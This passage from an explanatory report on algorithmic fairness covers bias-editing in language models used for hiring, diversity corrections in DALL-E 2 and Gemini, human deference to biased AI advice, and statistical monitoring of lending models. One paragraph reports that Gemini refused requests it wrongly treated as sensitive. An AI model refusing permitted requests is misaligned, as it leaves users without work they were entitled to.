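| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The drop in MMLU accuracy was negligible for the first two models, but the smallest one got about 37 more questions wrong in every thousand. An employer would also need to check how well the model screens CVs, which MMLU doesn't measure.

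Like training under a constraint, the method requires group data during development but not for each applicant. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an employer can edit an open model that it runs itself but has to rely on the provider if it uses GPT or Claude over the internet. The study covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women.

### Mixed results from other tests

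Other attempts to change activations have had less success. Karvonen and Marks describe work by Nguyen and Tan, also from 2025, that removed race information from two small models. Removing it cut bias by about half, but the correction transferred poorly to prompts with a different format.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested *steering*, which pushes activations along a chosen direction, as a way to reduce six models' preference for standard English. Steering beat prompting and additional training on every measure of bias. But bias fell by only 7% to 21% on one measure, which was based on the probabilities the models assigned to each dialect's wording.

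*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines models whose decisions look fair although their activations still differ by group. The difference grew from layer to layer, but steering worked only in the middle layers. A developer who edits the layer with the largest difference could therefore have little effect on the model's decisions.

Steering has more obvious problems when the model writes text. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a model completing "Women are not suitable for" replaced its original stereotype with incoherent text about recruiting Afghans. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) sorts 47 texts from a small steered model into five kinds of failure. In five of the texts, some of the original bias remained. For example, the model answered "Boys are careless" by attributing a lack of awareness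 and responsibility to people of all genders.

A model can go wrong in many more ways when writing free text than when giving a yes-or-no answer, so these failures are consistent with the hiring results. But they show that an employer can't assume an edit that works for screening will also produce usable rejection letters.

### DALL-E 2 and Gemini's false history

A request for a picture of "a firefighter" doesn't specify the person's race or sex, so an image generator has to choose them. Its choices tend to follow its training images, and one result is the gender bias that Girrbach and colleagues traced to web captions.

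Even a well-meant change to training images can add bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data created or amplified the model's bias towards certain groups. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that filters for sexual and violent content had removed a disproportionate number of images of women. Loosening the broadest filters reduced DALL·E 3's bias against generating women.

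OpenAI also changed how the finished DALL-E 2 system handled requests. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022) dates the change to 18 July 2022. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, the system now varied the people in the pictures. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company gave no starting level, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

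OpenAI's stated goal was to reflect the diversity of the world's population. A developer could instead aim for the actual make-up of each profession or for equal numbers of each group. These targets would produce different pictures of firefighters, and better data can't show which target is right.

Google's chatbot Gemini applied such a correction even to requests with a factual answer. In February 2024, users found that it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

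Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

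The first error is hard to prevent with a simple rule. A request for a picture of a Viking specifies no race, so it would also meet the condition OpenAI had described for DALL-E 2. To handle it correctly, the system has to account for how the historical setting limits who can plausibly appear. Google would have needed to test requests where variety was wrong as well as requests where it was missing. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google turned the feature back on.

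### Do people correct biased advice?

Many employers rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard in an online experiment in which 528 people in the United States chose candidates for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds in which participants weren't paying attention.

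Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, which forced them to favour one racial group. The table shows how often they chose more white candidates than non-white ones for high-status jobs, depending on the recommendations they saw.

| Simulated AI advice | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Participants who favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
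| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly pro-non-white | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched neutral or moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and departed only slightly from extreme ones. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs after advice that strongly favoured non-white candidates than after no advice.

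Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. They chose stereotype-defying candidates about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

The experiment probably overstates how readily an experienced recruiter would follow a model. The participants were paid volunteers under time pressure, and nobody's job was at stake. The qualified candidates were also equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. But real applicants for the same job are often hard to rank, and biased advice can most easily decide the outcome in those cases.

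Field data from Jobindex are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 recruitment jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters could look at a list of 100 recommended candidates before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. Each figure below is the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men, relative to all the CVs available that month.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
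|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Found by recruiters after they had checked the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the list contacted women at 0.85 times the rate of men overall, the most balanced result. They chose when to use it, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the list may not have caused the improvement over recruiters who skipped it. The comparison also doesn't adjust for qualifications. But the people recruiters contacted from the list were more balanced than the model's top recommendations, so recruiters didn't just copy the model.

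The two settings differ in ways that could explain the results. Jobindex recruiters saw an average of 106 candidates for each job and could search for more, while the experiment's participants had only five CVs and a recommendation. In the hospital study described earlier, doctors who saw a patient's risk score also did little to correct its bias.

A legal right to human review, such as the one in Colorado's new law, may therefore achieve little if the reviewer sees the model's recommendation first and has only a few minutes. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that few regulations address this loss of independent judgement. An employer could ask reviewers to record their own choice before they see the recommendation. It could also withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases and compare reviewers' choices with and without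 it.

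## Monitoring group outcomes after launch

A bias correction that works on past cases can fail on new ones. When Amsterdam piloted its reweighted welfare model, the gaps the city had tried to close reversed, and the city noticed only because it kept counting errors by group. A lender that has lowered its threshold for group B needs similar counts, but they can take months to become reliable. Few people from a group may apply, the lender may not know who belongs to it, and repayment records arrive late or never. The lender's decisions also affect which data it collects next.

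### What to record

For each application, including those refused, the lender should record the date, the model version, the score, the threshold, the final decision and the decision the model would have made without the correction. If group B's approval rate rises from 30% to 44%, the cause could be the correction or a stronger set of applicants, and the lender can distinguish the two by comparing the two decisions stored for each application. In the loan example, lowering the threshold changed the decision for 58 people in group B, and the lender can track how many of them repay.

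It also needs each person's group, or an estimate of it, stored where the decision software cannot read it.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the lender approves 55% of group A and 44% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.8. The number of applicants it needs from each group to tell these rates apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, so that a lender with no gap has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The answer is about 320 from each group, or 32 days if the smaller group supplies ten applicants a day.

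Even then, the lender would miss the gap one time in five. If it measured an 11-point gap, the margin of error would be nearly eight points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times the sample, or about 1,290 applicants from each group. Equal opportunity also takes longer to check, because only creditworthy applicants count. If group B supplies ten applicants a day and 40% of them would repay, four a day count. Distinguishing a true positive rate of 83% from one of 73% takes about 265 creditworthy applicants from each group, or 66 days, even if the lender learned immediately who would repay. The original comparison of approval rates would take most of a year for a combination of characteristics that supplies one applicant a day.

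### Why daily checks raise false alarms

The 32-day figure assumes that the lender waits and tests once. If it tests every day and reacts to the first significant result, a false alarm becomes more likely. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports that a 5% false alarm rate grows to 14% after five equally spaced checks and 37% after 100. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 25% after 20 checks and 32% after 50, so a lender with no gap between groups that checked on each of 32 days would have a false alarm rate between 25% and 32%.

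A lender that plans its checks in advance can make each one stricter. With three checks, for example, it could require significance at about the 2.2% level each time. For a design with two checks, *Sequential Analysis* calculates that the maximum sample is 10% larger than for a single test, but the average sample is 22% smaller when the expected effect is real, because the test often stops early.

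Monitoring a live system has no planned end. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that remains valid however often a lender checks the results. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and considers applicants in pairs, one from each group. Suppose she bets 20% of her money that group A will do better. If the lender approves only the applicant from A, her money grows by 20%. If it approves only the applicant from B, she loses 20%, and if both get the same answer, her money stays the same.

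When the approval rates are equal, the bettor's money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The lender can therefore raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 units. To catch a gap in either direction, the lender can bet half a unit on each group and raise the alarm when either half grows to 20 units.

With approval rates of 55% and 44% and a 20% stake, an alarm would take about 310 pairs on average. The chance of an alarm would reach 80% after about 430 pairs, compared with 320 for a single test. The lender would not know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues' method estimates it from earlier pairs, which adds some delay.

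They tested the method on credit, census and insurance data. Repeated ordinary tests were occasionally faster, but only when their false alarm rates were above 50%. In a separate simulation with 100 checks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) found false alarms in 37.6% of studies with uncorrected tests and 2.2% with a method from the same family as the betting test.

Few lenders need to know about a gap of half a point. Chugg and colleagues also describe a version of the test that ignores gaps within a chosen tolerance. Detecting an 11-point gap takes more than three times as long with a five-point tolerance as with no tolerance, because the gap exceeds the tolerance by only six points.

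Commercial tools often judge each period separately. According to Narla, Amazon SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each period of live data and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. With 70 applicants from each group in a week, the measured gap between groups has a margin of error of about 16 points. If the allowed range were five points either way, a steady 11-point gap would trigger an alert in only about one week in ten.

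Narla instead uses a *CUSUM*, a running total of small excesses. Suppose the lender subtracts five points from each week's gap, adds the result to the total, never lets the total fall below zero, and sets the alarm at 30. A steady 11-point gap would trigger the alarm after about six weeks on average. If there were no real gap, random variation would trigger it about once in seven years.

### Estimating race from surname and address

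US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, except for mortgages. Lenders and regulators therefore often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

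where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and that 4 in 10,000 people from B and 1 in 10,000 from A live in the applicant's area. The estimate is 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or an 80% chance that the applicant belongs to B. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which fails when relatives live near each other.

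*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tests a method that infers race from first names and other data against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the people the method labelled Black, 26% had reported another race, as had 14% of those it labelled white. It labelled about a third of Black voters as white.

Such mistakes can hide a gap by mixing the groups. If one in five people in each estimated group belongs to the other, the lender would measure approval rates of 52.8% and 46.2% instead of 55% and 44%. The 11-point gap would appear as 6.6 points, and the impact ratio as 0.875 instead of 0.8. The sample needed from each group would rise from about 320 to about 900, which would take 90 days to collect.

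If the lender knew the error rates, it could divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true gap, but only if the errors in estimating race were unrelated to its lending decisions. They usually are related, because where people live predicts both their estimated race and their finances.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how inferring people's group from where they live can exaggerate a gap in approval rates. For example, a rich neighbourhood might have 70 people from group A and 30 from B, and a poor one 30 from A and 70 from B. If a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure 100% and 0%.

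The alternative is to count each person as a fraction of each group. In this example, that gives the right answer because the lender treats neighbours alike. But it understates the gap if people from A do better than their neighbours from B. Chen and colleagues found both errors in about 17 million mortgage records that included applicants' actual race. When location alone was the proxy, assigning people to a single group each overstated the gaps, and counting fractions understated them. Imana and colleagues report that Meta's advertising system assigns people to a single group each, using a 50% threshold.

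The two kinds of error also had opposite effects on the measured gap in the North Carolina data. Xin and colleagues matched voters to average car insurance prices by postcode, age and sex, and found that Black voters' prices were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the estimated labels gave a gap of $3.42 because the errors were related to local prices.

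Better statistics can reduce the error in estimating disparities when race isn't recorded. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proposes a regression on estimated race probabilities that can leave out applicants' addresses. On partly simulated Los Angeles mortgage data, a version with income-adjusted probabilities cut the typical error in the Black–white approval ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to approval once race is known. The researchers work for a company in this field.

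Without such an assumption, the data usually cannot determine the size of the gap. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants in an area belong to group A and 30 to B, and the lender approved 60. Those 60 could include none of the applicants from B or all 30, so B's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) calculates the full range of gaps that fit the data. In the paper's mortgage test, which used county and income instead of surnames, the ranges included a gap of zero.

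A lender that also offers mortgages could test its estimates on its mortgage applicants, whose race it records. It should report the range of results from several methods, because an estimate near a legal or internal limit may be above the limit under one method and below it under another.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A lender can count approvals the same day, but a borrower may take years to repay. The lender could use missed payments in the first few months as an early label for default, but this would mislead if one group's borrowers more often missed a payment and then caught up. The lender should therefore compare early and final outcomes by group as loans end.

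*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) simulated late labels for a program that chooses between models while it runs. When accuracy was the only goal, average delays of up to 1,000 decisions lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. However, a lender with 25 applicants a day would make 1,000 decisions in only 40 days.

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. After the threshold change, the lender has approved 133 people in group B who repay and refused 222 others. The group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all 222 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops bounds of this kind for judging whether a model offers an acceptable balance of accuracy and fairness. It applies the same assumption about the missing outcomes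 to the current model and the alternatives. Otherwise, a lender could make either look better by assuming that more refused applicants would have repaid under one model than under another.

The most direct remedy is *random acceptance*, the random sample of extra loans described earlier. In the loan example, 27 of the 222 refused people in group B would have repaid, so lending to 100 of them at random would produce about 12 repayments and 88 defaults. The lender could then estimate the group's true positive rate as between about 76% and 91%. The losses would equal the earnings from 516 good loans, and 88 people would have a default on their record.

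Making the loans a tenth of the size would cut the lender's losses by about 90%, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. The lender could also buy credit records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, but those records leave out people every lender refused.

### When decisions produce the next data

Missing outcomes become more damaging when a company retrains its model on the results of its own decisions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching neighbourhood. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour, which makes a patrol in the same place more likely the next day.

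Suppose police send out one patrol a day, with a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either neighbourhood, but early luck has led the model to send 80% of patrols to the first. Over 1,000 days, the police would discover about 80 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. The new data would seem to confirm the original split, although the neighbourhoods are identical. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the model eventually sends almost every patrol there.

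Ensign and colleagues' correction discards a larger share of discoveries from the neighbourhood the police visit more. The chance of keeping a discovery equals the other neighbourhood's share of the balls. At the 80–20 split, the police would keep 20% of the first neighbourhood's 80 discoveries and 80% of the second's 20, which is 16 from each. The mix of balls in the urn then moves towards the true crime rates. Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. The model leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols, which would complicate the real data.

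Field evidence is limited. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when patrols followed an algorithm and days when they followed crime analysts. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold such software. The trial could not detect a bias shared by the algorithm and the analysts, and both worked from police records.

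A lender can create a similar loop. If early defaults lead it to refuse nearly everyone in a postcode, it collects few new repayment records there and has little evidence for changing its policy. Accepting some applicants at random breaks the loop because the lender keeps collecting data from every area. When the lender retrains its model, it should give each random loan more weight, in proportion to the number of similar applicants it refused.

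### When extra loans lower a group's credit scores

A correction can also change the people it is meant to help. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied one round of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it. In their simulations, a repaid loan added 75 points and a default removed 150, so a loan raised a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying was above two in three.

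We can apply the same figures to the 400 people in group B. The lender would have to add 42 people to reach demographic parity, and in the last row, we assume that 12 of them would repay.

| Policy | Repay | Default | Average change in group B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 100 | 20 | +11.3 points |
| Equal opportunity | 133 | 45 | +8.1 points |
| Demographic parity | 145 | 75 | −0.9 points |

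Under equal opportunity, the group's average score rises, but by less than under the old threshold. Demographic parity lowers the average, which will make it harder for the group's members to get their next loans. Liu and colleagues proved that either constraint can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. They also found that a constraint is more likely to help if the scores understate the group's ability to repay.

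The lender should track defaults among people it approved only because of the correction. Of the 58 people added under equal opportunity, 33 repay, or 57%, which is below the two-thirds needed to raise their average score. The extra loans may still have value, since a borrower who repays may gain a home or a business, which the score does not measure.

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) extended the lending model to many rounds in *Fairness is not static*. Equalising true positive rates at every step did not equalise them over the whole simulation, because the groups' credit scores changed over time. These simulations use simple rules for how scores change, so a lender would need its own repayment records to find out which outcome applies.

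### Monitors that report after every decision

A *runtime monitor* updates its estimate of the gap between groups after each decision. Unlike a fairness shield, it never changes a decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that return a range for the gap and a confidence level, such as "between 3 and 19 points, with 95% confidence". The range narrows as decisions accumulate. In tests on simulated lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

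The meaning of "95%" depends on the monitor. With a *pointwise* guarantee, each day's range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but over a long enough period some of the ranges will almost certainly miss it. A *uniform* guarantee gives a 95% chance that every range, including future ones, contains the true value. A lender that may act on any day's reading needs the uniform guarantee, which requires wider ranges.

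Both kinds depend on assumptions about how the system behaves. Henzinger and colleagues' monitors rely on the underlying probabilities staying fixed. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) covers populations that change in response to decisions. But Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can judge long-run fairness if the system may change in any way. A lender could treat groups A and B equally for its first 10,000 decisions and then refuse everyone from group B, and nothing in the first 10,000 would reveal it.

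*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for monitoring high-stakes decisions and suggests that such monitoring can support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes how an auditor outside the company can also use a sequential test, sending test cases to a deployed model until the evidence shows whether the gap between groups is within a set tolerance. The result applies to real applicants only if the test cases resemble them.

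### When to alert, correct, roll back or stop

The lender should write its rules before launch, when nobody yet knows which result would be convenient. The following rules would suit the loan example.

| Action | When to take it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A sequential test finds a gap above the tolerance, or group data stop arriving | Check for recording errors and changes in who applies |
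| Correct | The gap is real and the lender has found a likely cause | Set new thresholds on recent files and test them on others |
| Roll back | The gap began after an update, and the previous version does better on the same recent applications | Restore the previous version |
| Stop | The harm is serious and no available version stays within the limit | Switch to another process and measure that too |

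The tolerance and the false alarm rate should depend on the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm about a loan model may take up a few days of an analyst's time, whereas a missed gap in pretrial detention keeps people in jail. Monitoring for a detention model should therefore alert on weaker evidence, and the operator may need to suspend the model during the investigation.

The monitor may raise no alarm even when the system is unfair. After a week with 70 applicants from each group, the lender has little chance of detecting an 11-point gap, so each report should state the smallest gap the lender could reliably have detected. After any correction, the lender should start a new count, because decisions made by the old version would otherwise hide a new problem or prolong an alarm about one already fixed.

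The lender should also set a limit on defaults among the people it approved because of the correction. If most of them default, it should raise group B's threshold again, even if that reopens the gap in approval rates. It should offer smaller loans or look for better data instead.
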